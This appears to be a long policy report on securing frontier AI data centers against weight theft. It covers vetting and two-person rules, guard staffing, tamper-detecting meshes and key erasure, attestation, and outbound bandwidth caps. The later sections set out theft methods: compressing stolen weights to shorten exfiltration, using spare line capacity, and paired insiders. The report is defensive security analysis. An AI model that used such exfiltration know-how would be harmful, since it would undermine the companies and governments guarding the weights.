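The vestibules at each entrance have sensors that detect a second person and a login that requires more than a badge, because a badge reader alone does not verify who is carrying the badge. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. They said a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at a Google building to hide the engineer's absence in China.

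Escort rules are standard at classified sites. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires visitors to a Top Secret area to sign a log and stay with someone on the unescorted-access list. STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2025) gives a Secret clearance as the minimum for unescorted access around equipment for SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. Secret is the middle of the three main US clearance levels. The SL5 draft requires the highest level of its own private vetting, partly because that vetting is weaker than the government's.

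Two details of the entry rule look unworkable as written. Red zones include any office with network access to protected models, so researchers at a terminal in San Francisco would apparently need the vetting designed for weight custodians, or a custodian escorting them all day. The rule also makes no exception for emergencies, so guards answering an alarm would need SenL-5 themselves or would have to wait for an escort while the five minutes ran out. US nuclear rules avoid this problem by limiting unescorted access only "during non-emergency conditions" and requiring prompt entry for emergency workers.

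A June 2026 update eases the office problem, at least in its wording. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* requires the strictest vetting only for people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a much smaller group than everyone who works in a red zone. A binding standard would benefit from using the same threshold and adding a separate rule for guards.

Two-person integrity covers physical presence, while dual authorization requires a system to refuse a sensitive command until two people approve it. The draft leaves companies to list the sensitive operations, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. At least one approver of any operation on weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Companies can enforce dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone, which is much harder to evade than a written policy. NIST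 suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. It also cautions companies to consider the risk of waiting for two approvals when safety requires an immediate response, which is relevant to any command to shut down a facility.

### How many people a campus needs

A week has 168 hours. An employee paid for 40 hours a week spends about 34 of them at the post, after subtracting holidays, sickness and training. Keeping one post filled around the clock therefore takes 168 ÷ 34, or about five employees, and a post that needs two people at a time takes about ten.

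The table shows how quickly staff numbers add up at a hypothetical campus with modest guard coverage and three pairs of repair staff on duty day and night.

| Post | People on duty at once | Hours covered per week | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle gate | 2 | 168 | 10 |
| Entrances to protected halls | 2 | 168 | 10 |
| Alarm control room | 2 | 168 | 10 |
| Response team | 4 | 168 | 20 |
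| Repair crews | 6 | 168 | 30 |
| Escorts for vendors | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Total | | | 84 |

Ordinary data centers have few staff for their size. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the first campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, would have about 100 full-time employees. Meta announced 500 permanent jobs for a larger campus in Louisiana. These figures cover every kind of work and may omit contract guards, so the comparison is rough. Still, 84 people for a few guard posts and repair teams would be a large addition at a site like Abilene.

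The wages would be small next to the price of the chips. At $150,000 per employee, the whole group would cost $12.6 million a year, while a gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. Recruitment is the harder problem. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says*, industry panelists described trouble finding skilled workers in remote areas, and one listed a shortage of guards among the everyday risks. Strict vetting would shrink an already small pool of applicants.

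A company could reduce its on-site staff by doing repairs only during the day. Keeping three pairs on duty for 60 hours a week takes about 11 employees, instead of 30 for round-the-clock coverage, and the halls can stay locked and empty at night. Broken machines would have to wait until morning, so the company would need more spares to keep a training run going. This may be worthwhile for a site that holds very valuable weights.

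### What nuclear plants require

US nuclear plants are the closest civilian example of a mandatory guard force. The main federal rule, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), requires a plant's owner to be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize an attack up to the "design basis threat", the government's definition of the attackers a plant must be ready for. No such official definition exists for AI data centers, although RAND's attacker categories could provide a starting point.

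The rule requires at least ten armed responders to be available inside the protected area at all times. By the arithmetic above, that takes about 50 employees. Expanding the invented campus's response team from four people to ten would raise the campus's total from 84 employees to 114. At least one security leader with authority to direct the force must also be on site at all times, with no other duties that would interfere with that role.

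*Armed Response*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission page, explains that on-site guards may use deadly force if necessary and that local police and the FBI may arrive only later. Legislators should hesitate before giving guards at AI data centers the same authority. A successful attack on a reactor could release radiation within hours, so the justification for stopping it by force is obvious. Stolen model weights could also do great harm, but less directly, and a guard may have trouble telling a thief from a lost contractor.

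Nuclear plants also vet anyone with unescorted access through an authorization process, drug and alcohol testing, and continuing checks of their trustworthiness. Before admitting someone, a plant checks shared industry lists to see whether another licensed site is currently denying that person access. AI companies could adopt a shared list fairly easily, and it would stop someone who lost access at one laboratory for security reasons from getting a badge at another. People on the list would need a way to challenge mistakes.

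A related rule in the eCFR requires sites to escort visitors and to record each visitor's employer, citizenship, purpose and host in a register kept for three years. Nuclear plants must apply a two-person rule in their most sensitive areas only when they have credible information about a threat. The SL5 draft is stricter and requires a two-person rule permanently, because an intelligence service trying to copy weights is unlikely to give any warning.

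The nuclear rules may soon loosen. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed replacing many detailed requirements with performance goals that each plant could meet in its own way. The commission estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all for industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

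The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely entirely on local police. Comments on the proposal closed on July 27, and by October the commission was describing a different rule, on the reuse of test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's reform order.

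A standard for AI data centers would face the same choice between a fixed number of guards and a performance goal. A fixed number is easy to check, but it wastes money at some sites and leaves others short of guards. A performance goal adapts to the site, but it works only if someone tests whether the guards can meet it, as is done with mock attacks at nuclear plants. Requiring guards to respond within five minutes, and testing them with unannounced drills, seems a better starting point than copying the minimum of ten guards.

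### Resident inspectors

The NRC also stations its own inspectors at operating reactors, generally at least two per site. They have offices there and can observe routine work unannounced, which makes it much harder for a company to prepare for an inspection. The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant, to keep them from growing too close to the company.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider similar arrangements for enforcing a halt to dangerous AI development. That is a much larger aim than a security baseline, but the tools overlap. They list periodic inspections to count chips, continuous oversight by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, and audit teams inside AI companies, like the compliance monitors in finance. They see no technological obstacle to the first two, but expect audit teams to take significant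 work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that auditors of the largest data centers could receive detailed, anonymized reports on how customers use the chips, and could check the chips for tampering.

Resident inspectors would give a security baseline the outside check that the SL5 draft lacks. They could see whether pairs stay together, whether escorts pay attention, and whether former employees still have working badges, a lapse the industry panel also raised. Paper audits are poor at catching these failures because they rely on documents the company writes.

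On-site inspectors could confirm that the doors are locked, but they would see much less of what the machines are doing. A rack training a dangerous model can look identical to one training a harmless model. Inspectors would need access to logs or signed reports from the chips to confirm that the right software is running.

Covering 20 campuses with two inspectors each would take 40 people, a manageable number. Finding people who understand both physical security and AI clusters is harder, and keeping them may be even harder. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition at the nuclear regulator and a budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. An AI inspectorate would also compete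 for staff with some of the highest-paying companies in the world.

### Every extra person is a possible insider

The main objection to more staff is that each new employee is another person an attacker could bribe, threaten or plant. If one employee in a thousand worked for a hostile intelligence service, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance of having at least one among 84 employees would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁴, or about 8 percent. With twice as many employees, it would be about 15 percent.

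Some designers therefore remove people altogether. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) presents a design exercise for an AI data center meant to withstand a hostile state. The team chose "minimal on-site presence", along with fixed software, no networking and tight limits on what may be brought in. It also accepted intermittent service, which makes the small staff possible. A training campus cannot let expensive machines sit idle for long, so it can use only part of this approach.

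The usual defense combines vetting, pairing and compartments. Vetting lowers the chance of hiring an agent, pairing means one agent is not enough, and compartments limit what any agent can reach. These measures work well against a single recruit, but pairing is weaker against an intelligence service that has recruited two people. The campus in the table has 30 repair staff, who form nine pairs a day in eight-hour shifts. If the company assigns pairs at random, any two particular people will work together about once every 48 days, so two agents could wait until they are paired. Cameras, exit searches and approvals from a separate department would make it harder for them to act once they are.

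Insider risk also depends on the job. Guards at the outer gate never need to touch a server, so adding ten of them creates far less risk than adding ten people to the repair crews. Guards who answer alarms fall in between, since they enter the halls rarely and on camera. A standard could therefore permit many perimeter guards while limiting rack access to as few people as repairs require.

A data center rule would also leave some insiders uncovered. For example, an employee could hide a recording device in an executive conference room in an office, where an ordinary badge might be enough to get in. Requiring staff to work in pairs in server halls would not prevent this. Sweeping meeting rooms for electronics and banning personal devices from the most sensitive ones would be more relevant.

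### The limits of private vetting

*AI Security Priorities* recommends checking applicants' finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use, employment gaps and social media behavior. These checks can reveal someone who is vulnerable to a bribe. They are much less likely to expose a trained agent with a clean record, because any evidence is probably in classified files that companies cannot search.

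The company usually cannot ask the government to search them either. As RAND explains, federal vetting is for people who work for the government or on its behalf, and a technician who maintains a private company's commercial model does neither. The SL5 Task Force's June update therefore offers two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The task force considers this the strongest option but warns that it may need new legal authority. The other is the company-run system of sensitivity levels, which laboratories can start without permission but which would benefit greatly from government information. The update says that vetting at the highest levels is still an area of research.

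As a cheaper intermediate step, the government could share warnings without giving anyone a security clearance. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the AI Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, give companies usable intelligence about insider threats. A company might then learn how foreign intelligence services are approaching its staff, but not whether a particular applicant is working for one.

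National security professionals told Harris and Harris that the government's Top Secret clearance process is too slow and ignores useful information, including much that is public. A criminal record in one county may go unnoticed after someone moves across the country. Harris and Harris want a better process for AI work, with cross-checked travel histories and family locations, continuous monitoring, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They acknowledge that such measures invade privacy, slow research and frustrate researchers. They also want an executive order to protect laboratories from lawsuits when they dismiss people who fail these checks.

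Nationality makes screening staff especially difficult. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading US laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high portion of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris argue that China's government puts pressure on people, including some US citizens, through their relatives and property in China. That is a reason to examine what pressure each person faces. If laboratories excluded people by nationality, they would lose many of their best staff and still miss US-born employees who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as gambling debts.

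Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) favors vetting based on individual risk and notes that most employees never need controlled information. It recommends that laboratories log staff queries to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information on request and file-access logs would not record it.

Data center staff would be easier to clear than researchers. Each site has a few dozen repair workers and guards, and a company can replace them more easily than it can replace a leading researcher. A government willing to clear private employees could start with the people who can physically reach the racks and leave researchers for later.

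## Hardware tripwires

Hardware tripwires are meant to catch someone who opens a machine while nobody is watching, a threat that vetting and escorts do little to address. A sensor detects a physical change, such as a door opening or a wire breaking, and a circuit determines whether the change counts as tampering. If it does, the tripwire sounds an alarm, leaves a mark for an inspector to find, or makes a chip erase its secrets (zeroization).

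An alarm works only if guards respond to it. Tripwires that leave lasting evidence of tampering don't need an immediate response, but the owner may not learn of the intrusion until the next inspection, long after the weights have been stolen. Zeroization, which automatically erases secrets when a sensor detects tampering, can stop a theft even if no one responds. It also does the most damage of the three in a false alarm, so designers have to decide which secrets are worth erasing automatically.

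### Buildings and racks

The outermost tripwires are ordinary burglar alarms. A magnetic switch detects a door opening, and an infrared sensor detects a warm body moving across a room. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires such alarms in red zones, following the rules for SCIFs. The technology is mature, and a hall needs few enough sensors that staff can check each alarm in person.

Repairs make motion detectors less useful. A detector reacts to a technician just as it does to a thief, so control room staff have to ignore it while people are working. In a hall with repair crews on duty day and night, it would be useless most of the time. If the company does repairs only during a 60-hour working week, it can arm the detectors for the other 108 hours.

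Racks have less protection than the rooms around them. The SL5 draft requires shielding on racks, but the shielding does not detect an opened door. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a project to fill this gap with a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centers. The team would first study how data centers handle security and maintenance, then choose among seals, locks and cameras, and ideally have a red team attack the result. The work would cost very little compared with a single large cluster. The proposal estimates that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years.

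Enclosures also have to be opened for repairs. Suppose a campus has 100,000 accelerators, and one in twenty needs hands-on work each year. Staff would open racks about 5,000 times a year, or 14 times a day. The security system would need to match each opening to a work order and to the two people authorized to carry it out. A thief's best chance might be to do unauthorized work during a legitimate repair. A door switch would not detect this, so cameras and a second technician are better protection.

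### How a card erases its own keys

The best-developed tripwires are in hardware security modules, which banks and governments use to store encryption keys and compute with them. A good example is IBM's 4770, a plug-in card for the company's mainframes. IBM (2023) describes the card's defenses in detail in a public security policy.

A detection mesh surrounds the card's electronics. In the simplest designs, the mesh is a web of fine conductors, and a circuit continuously measures their electrical resistance. A small memory inside the mesh holds the most important keys, and batteries power this memory whenever the computer is off. If someone breaks through the mesh, a tamper controller overwrites the memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond. The erasure doesn't involve the card's application software, so a bug in that software cannot block it.

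The card can act this quickly because it has little to erase. It keeps other long-term secrets in ordinary flash memory, encrypted with a key held in the powered memory, so they are useless once that key is erased. An AI company could protect stored checkpoints the same way. Overwriting several terabytes takes a while, but erasing the 256-bit key to an encrypted checkpoint has the same effect.

The card also monitors its temperature and power supply, because electronics can behave unpredictably outside their normal range. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) calls this environmental failure protection. In what IBM calls a "soft" event, such as a temperature below 0 or above 83 degrees Celsius, the card stops working until conditions return to normal, but keeps its keys. In a "hard" event, it erases the keys and never works again, because it cannot start up without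 them. Hard events include a broken mesh, a temperature below about −38 or above about 90 degrees, a nearly flat battery and a severe overvoltage.

At the hot end, the temperature that pauses the card is only seven degrees below the one that permanently disables it. The installation manual for the previous model, the 4769, warns that setting off a sensor "by tampering or accident" permanently destroys the card, and tells owners not to remove battery power (IBM, 2021). The sensors are active from the time of manufacture, so even shipping is a risk. For the 4770, IBM specifies an insulated box with gel packs and a shipping range of −34 to 60 degrees.

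If a card's keys are backed up, the data it protects can be recovered after the card is lost. The 4770 can export encrypted copies of users' keys to be stored elsewhere. It can also split a key into several parts, so that anyone with fewer than the required number learns nothing about it. The owner can later combine enough parts to load the key into a new card. These backups make automatic erasure tolerable. It would be reckless to build a tripwire that could erase the only copy of anything valuable.

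Newer designs are meant to work without a battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh whose tiny manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint. The device measures the fingerprint and calculates its main key from it instead of storing the key. Damaging the mesh changes the fingerprint. Ordinary environmental changes also alter it slightly, and the device has to tolerate those without missing a careful attack. The paper calls this a dilemma, and a battery-powered mesh has a version of the same problem.

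### FIPS 140-3 and network encryptors

Buyers can compare such devices using NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), usually known as FIPS 140-3. US federal agencies must use it when they encrypt sensitive but unclassified information, and private companies may adopt it. It has four levels, which are unrelated to RAND's security levels. Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 3 is the first to require that the device detect tampering and respond to it. The table draws on summaries by atsec (2019), a security testing company, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for chip customers.

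| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where sensors must detect tampering | Removable covers and doors | The entire enclosure |
| Response | Immediate erasure of unprotected secrets | The same |
| Enclosure | Strong case or coating that resists probing | The same, within a detection envelope |
| Abnormal temperature or voltage | Built-in protection, or tests showing that the device stays secure | Built-in protection |
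| Faults that an attacker induces on purpose | No specific requirement | Protection required |
| Operator login | Individual identity | More than one factor |

The first row is the most important. At Level 3, someone who gets through a wall without touching a cover or door may not trigger a sensor, so protection depends on the strength of the wall. At Level 4, breaking through any part of the enclosure is meant to trigger the tripwire.

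The SL5 draft sets Level 3 as the minimum for network encryptors, the devices that scramble traffic between facilities, but lists as an open question whether that is enough against a leading state. It suggests that encryptors certified by the National Security Agency for government use may be preferable, if the government cooperates. Doubt about Level 3 is reasonable because NIST aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and a frontier model may be worth far more than the secrets these devices usually protect. NIST also cautions that meeting the standard does not by itself make a device secure.

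Automatic erasure suits encryptors because a company needs so few of them. A link with two in series at each end uses four, so ten links use 40. If each one trips falsely once a century, the company will have one false trip every two and a half years on average, and it can keep spares. A binding standard could require Level 4 for encryptors, provided that suppliers can make such a device fast enough for the traffic.

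Legislators would need to specify which edition of the standard applies. The IBM cards earned Level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4553*, for a version of the 4769, had a sunset date of September 21, 2026, when all remaining certificates under that edition were due to move to a historical list. NIST tells agencies not to use that list for buying decisions. A law that required only "FIPS Level 4" would leave companies arguing over whether an expired certificate counts.

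### What accelerators would need

An accelerator is much harder to protect than a key-storage card. The 4770 draws at most 23 watts, while a current data-center accelerator can draw more than 1,000, nearly all of which becomes heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that an enclosure for AI chips must let this heat out without weakening the security boundary. It considers enclosures around single devices, servers or whole racks, and notes that existing anti-tamper techniques have had little testing on high-performance AI chips.

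The SL5 draft calls for each accelerator in a weight enclave to protect itself even if an attacker controls the server around it. The accelerator has a root of trust that holds an identity key from the factory and accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It keeps its encryption keys in storage that the server's main processor cannot read. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. After the calculation, it encrypts the results before restoring the server's access.

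Accelerators also have to encrypt everything they send to one another, because someone could tap the cables between them. Encryption cannot cover the calculation itself, since the chip has to work with the actual numbers. The draft therefore requires tamper protection around the computing cores, the memory and anywhere else that sensitive data is unencrypted. Each company chooses the mechanism, such as a mesh, based on its own threat assessment, and erasure is optional.

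Commercial chips do not provide adequate tripwires because their makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks, which tripwires are meant to guard against. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on confidential-computing hardware. Anyone who expects an attacker to open a server should therefore not rely on a promise that its chip protects data from the server's operator.

An attacker who controls the server may also be able to leak data using only software that the company has approved, by combining several harmless operations into a sequence that leaks it. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, a company could combine the steps of a calculation into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data,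 alone or in combination. That would not require help from the chip maker, but it could make the company's software more complicated.

Sensors inside a data center cannot detect changes made to a chip before it arrived. A saboteur at the factory might add a hidden circuit that bypasses every later protection. The draft asks chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. It also asks buyers to inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. A company with 100,000 accelerators could realistically inspect only a sample this way.

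### Attestation

A mesh can show that someone has opened a device, but not what software is running inside. Attestation provides a signed proof of a chip's identity and software, which another computer can check remotely.

As the chip starts up, it calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and stores the result where software cannot alter it. Before sending any weights, the computer that holds them sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that never leaves its hardware. Including the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The computer holding the weights checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware. It releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them, only if everything matches.

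Under the SL5 draft, accelerators also check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the servers between them. The company has to keep verifying them during operation and record the results in a log that reveals tampering. If an attacker installed altered firmware on one accelerator, that accelerator would be excluded from the training run.

Attestation depends on tamper protection, because someone who extracts a chip's signing key can use it on any computer to forge valid proof that approved firmware is running. Erasing the key on tampering prevents this and makes the intrusion detectable remotely. For example, each IBM card leaves the factory with a device key that signs test messages, so a card that has erased its key can no longer prove that it is genuine. A key that the manufacturer burns into an accelerator is harder to erase, and the operator would have to remove the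 chip from its list of trusted devices after the tripwire is triggered.

A valid attestation shows which firmware is running, but it does not show that the approved firmware is free of bugs, and an attacker may know of one.

### A thousand false trips a year

Even very reliable sensors produce many false alarms when there are enough of them. If the sensor on each of 100,000 accelerators gives one false alarm a century, the campus will have about 1,000 a year, or one every nine hours. With one real attack a year, about 999 in every 1,000 alarms would be false, and guards would soon stop rushing to respond.

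If each trip permanently disabled an accelerator, as a hard event does to an IBM card, the company would lose $40 million of hardware a year, assuming $40,000 per accelerator. Each trip might also stop the training run while staff isolate the accelerator and reload a checkpoint. If that took 20 minutes, the cluster would be idle for 333 hours a year, or almost 4 percent of the time. For $4 billion of accelerators with a four-year life, that idle time would cost another $38 million a year.

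Erasure would cost $78 million a year, but losing a frontier model could cost more. If a theft would do $500 million of damage, erasure pays for itself if it prevents one about every six years. If the accelerators could erase their working keys and return to service after an inspection, the hardware would survive, and erasure would only need to prevent one theft every 13 years. Nobody knows how often such thefts would occur, so it is unclear whether erasure is worth its cost, but recoverable erasure is a much better value, and buyers should ask chip makers for it.

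A single accelerator also holds only part of a large model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes in a compact format, so a thief would need the contents of at least 15 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The security system can therefore react mildly to one broken mesh and more strongly to several. If the false trips are independent, two will occur within an hour in the same 72-accelerator rack only about once every 12 years across the whole campus. A company could tolerate erasing the keys for an entire rack at that rate.

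But one fault can cause many false trips at once. A cooling failure heats thousands of accelerators together, and a power surge can hit every machine in a row of racks. If high temperature alone triggered erasure, one broken pump could wipe the keys in a whole hall. A saboteur could cause the same damage by attacking the cooling plant, which is usually easier to reach than the racks. Heat and unstable power are weaker evidence of an intruder than a broken mesh, so the safest response to them is to pause and keep the keys for as long as possible, as IBM's card does in a soft event.

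The table gives a reasonable division between erasing and alerting.

| Event | Response | Cost if the trip is false | Cost of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in a locked hall | Alarm | A wasted patrol | An intruder reaches the racks |
| Rack opened without a work order | Alarm, and no new keys for that rack | An idle rack | Someone alters or removes equipment |
| Moderate heat or voltage change | Pause, keep the keys | A short interruption | An attacker gets more time to interfere |
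| Encryptor's enclosure broken | Erase its keys | A link is down until staff fit a spare | An attacker may read traffic between sites |
| One accelerator's mesh broken | Erase its working keys, exclude it until inspection | A restart from a checkpoint | A thief gets part of a model |
| Several meshes broken in one rack | Erase the keys for the whole rack | A longer restart | A thief may get a whole model |
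| Failed attestation | Withhold weights and alert staff | An idle accelerator | Weights go to an altered chip |

A regulator should set limits for both missed attacks and false alarms. If a standard penalized only missed attacks, companies would buy very sensitive detectors and then ignore their alarms. Testers could measure missed attacks by opening equipment without warning, and could count false alarms from the company's logs.

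### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have used a simpler kind of tripwire for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, puts seals on containers and installs cameras to record what happens between visits. Each seal has unique features, so an operator can't replace a broken one with a copy. The seals and cameras let inspectors trust an earlier measurement without repeating it, though they don't stop anyone from taking material. If a seal is broken, the inspectors measure the contents again.

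The IAEA's practice of sealing nuclear material and checking the seals at later inspections transfers well to counting chips. An inspector could count the accelerators in a rack, seal the rack and check the seal on the next visit. The practice works badly for detecting the theft of weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas stealing uranium reduces the amount an inspector can measure in the container. Delays in detection are also more serious for weights, because a thief can use them at once. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long a state would need to turn material into a weapon, which is about a month for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

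Seals and cameras are more promising as a way for rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement about AI. The suspected cheat is then the data center's owner, who controls the building, the power supply and the guards, and can work on a sealed rack for weeks without interruption. An alarm that rings in the owner's control room would be useless to the other side. Evidence of tampering has to survive until a foreign inspector sees it, or leave the building as a signed message that the owner cannot forge.

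A thousand false trips a year would be far more dangerous here, because each could look like a violation. Sealing racks would reduce the number. At the same rate of one false trip a century per rack, about 1,400 racks would produce 14 a year, few enough for the two governments to investigate jointly. They would still have to agree on how to handle thousands of repairs, perhaps by keeping a foreign inspector on site to replace the seals.

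Each government would also worry that a camera used to confirm that nobody has opened a rack might record secrets, or that a sealed box from a rival's laboratory might contain a transmitter. The SL5 draft bans conferencing cameras and microphones from red zones. A verification agreement would need a clear exception for wired security cameras, and both sides would want to inspect them before installation.

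Tamper evidence works only against a government that cares about being caught, because one willing to break the agreement openly can cut the seals and continue. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats enclosures that could withstand an open attack by a state as a possible separate project. It suggests that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such enclosures are feasible.

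## Limits on outbound bandwidth

A bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the protected network, which slows a thief who breaks in remotely. Seals, meshes and door switches don't detect such a thief because they react only when someone touches the equipment.

A cap on outbound bandwidth relies on model weights being much larger than most of what a model legitimately sends out, such as a few paragraphs of text or a test score. A line too slow to carry the weights in any useful time can still carry this output. The cap also keeps working after other defenses have failed, because an attacker who controls every server in the hall still has to send the weights through the same slow line.

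### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a common speed for a server's network connection. It takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

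In the first case, the theft is over before anyone can respond. In the last case, the security team has three months to notice, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models detection as a fixed chance each day. If that chance were 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thief who needed 22 hours would succeed about 95 percent of the time, and one who needed 93 days would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

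An attacker must not be able to raise the cap, but one who takes over a network switch can raise a limit set in its software. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, recommends cables that physically cannot carry data above a low rate. Splitters on the outgoing fiber would also feed several independent counters, built from different hardware so that one hidden flaw could not compromise them all.

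The cap has to cover every outbound connection, including backup lines and the separate network that administrators use to manage servers. It also has to apply to the combined traffic of all sites that hold the same model, because a thief can take a different piece from each. Ten sites capped at 1 Mbit/s each allow 10 Mbit/s in total, which cuts the time needed to steal the model from 93 days to about nine.

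### Sites that serve the public

A site that answers the public's questions has to send out a lot of text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) gives an upper bound of about 17 bits per token for a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 260,000 needs about 18 bits. At 18 bits per token, a site that serves a million tokens a second sends out 18 Mbit/s, enough to carry the same trillion-parameter model out in about five days. Unless the operator compresses the text, it cannot set the cap below that rate without turning customers away.

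The largest services may be in a worse position. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 essay about the same research, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by one day. A reader commenting on the essay estimates 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data center per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes, which implies a delay of between a few hours and ten days.

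A thief could not easily use the whole line, because replacing every answer with pieces of the weights would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. But operators need spare capacity for busy hours. If the site above averaged 18 Mbit/s under a cap of 36 Mbit/s, the thief could use the idle half without disturbing anyone and still finish in five days. The operator therefore has to monitor the total volume as well as cap it.

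The table applies the formula to different kinds of site. The caps are illustrative.

| Site | What it has to send out | Cap | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of old checkpoints | Almost nothing | 10 kbit/s | 25 years |
| Training on a single campus | Test results and summaries of logs | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| Model used only by the company's staff | 50,000 tokens of text a second | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
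| Public text service | A million tokens a second | 18 Mbit/s | 5 days |
| Public video service | 1,000 video streams at 5 Mbit/s each | 5 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Training across several campuses | Updates about as large as the model | 400 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |

A bandwidth cap suits archives, single-campus training and internal use. For a public text service, it delays theft by a few days, which helps only if the operator can detect and stop the theft within that time. It offers almost no protection for video services or training across campuses.

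Even a training campus has to limit how much data it sends out. If each of 100,000 accelerators sent a 100-byte status report every minute, the reports alone would use 1.3 Mbit/s. The operator would have to combine them into summaries before they left the protected network.

### Compression helps both sides

An operator can lower the cap by compressing the model's answers. In Redwood Research's design, the valuable model runs in an inner data center, and an outer one deals with customers. Both also hold a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each next token of the answer, and the inner data center needs to send almost nothing when the prediction is good. The outer data center uses its own copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the full text.

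*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* tests this method on real chatbot conversations. A small general-purpose model compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions tuned to particular subjects reached 9 percent. At about four characters per token, 9 percent is roughly 3 bits per token instead of 18. The site serving a million tokens a second could then run on 3 Mbit/s, and stealing the model would take about a month.

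Text can be compressed further if its wording is allowed to change. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced responses to math and coding problems to about 3 percent of their original size. In a more extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and improves it by asking the large model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits cross the boundary. Among problems the large model could solve, this fixed 23 to 72 percent of the small model's failures on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work, and the method is too unreliable for a commercial service.

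Greenblatt hoped for a stronger limit, in which a company's best model would send out less data over its whole life than its own weights contain. He reasoned that a model might generate roughly as many tokens as it had trained on, and that compression might reach 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the lifetime output of a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would total a quarter of a terabyte. Usage has since grown. OpenAI was processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day through its developer interface in October 2025, according to the same reader's comment. If a tenth of those were output, all its models together would generate 20 trillion tokens in a little over three weeks. A lifetime limit now looks realistic only for models that a company uses only internally.

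A thief could also shorten the transfer by compressing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues shrank a small open model to about 1 bit per parameter, and after brief retraining it scored almost as well as before on a standard knowledge test. A thief can compress a model further than the company running it would, because the company needs a format that works quickly and the thief can accept a slow and expensive recovery. If the result held for the trillion-parameter model, the theft would take an eighth as long, falling from 93 days to 12 at 1 Mbit/s and from five days to 15 hours at 18 Mbit/s. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model, but the researchers found signs that larger models compress more easily.

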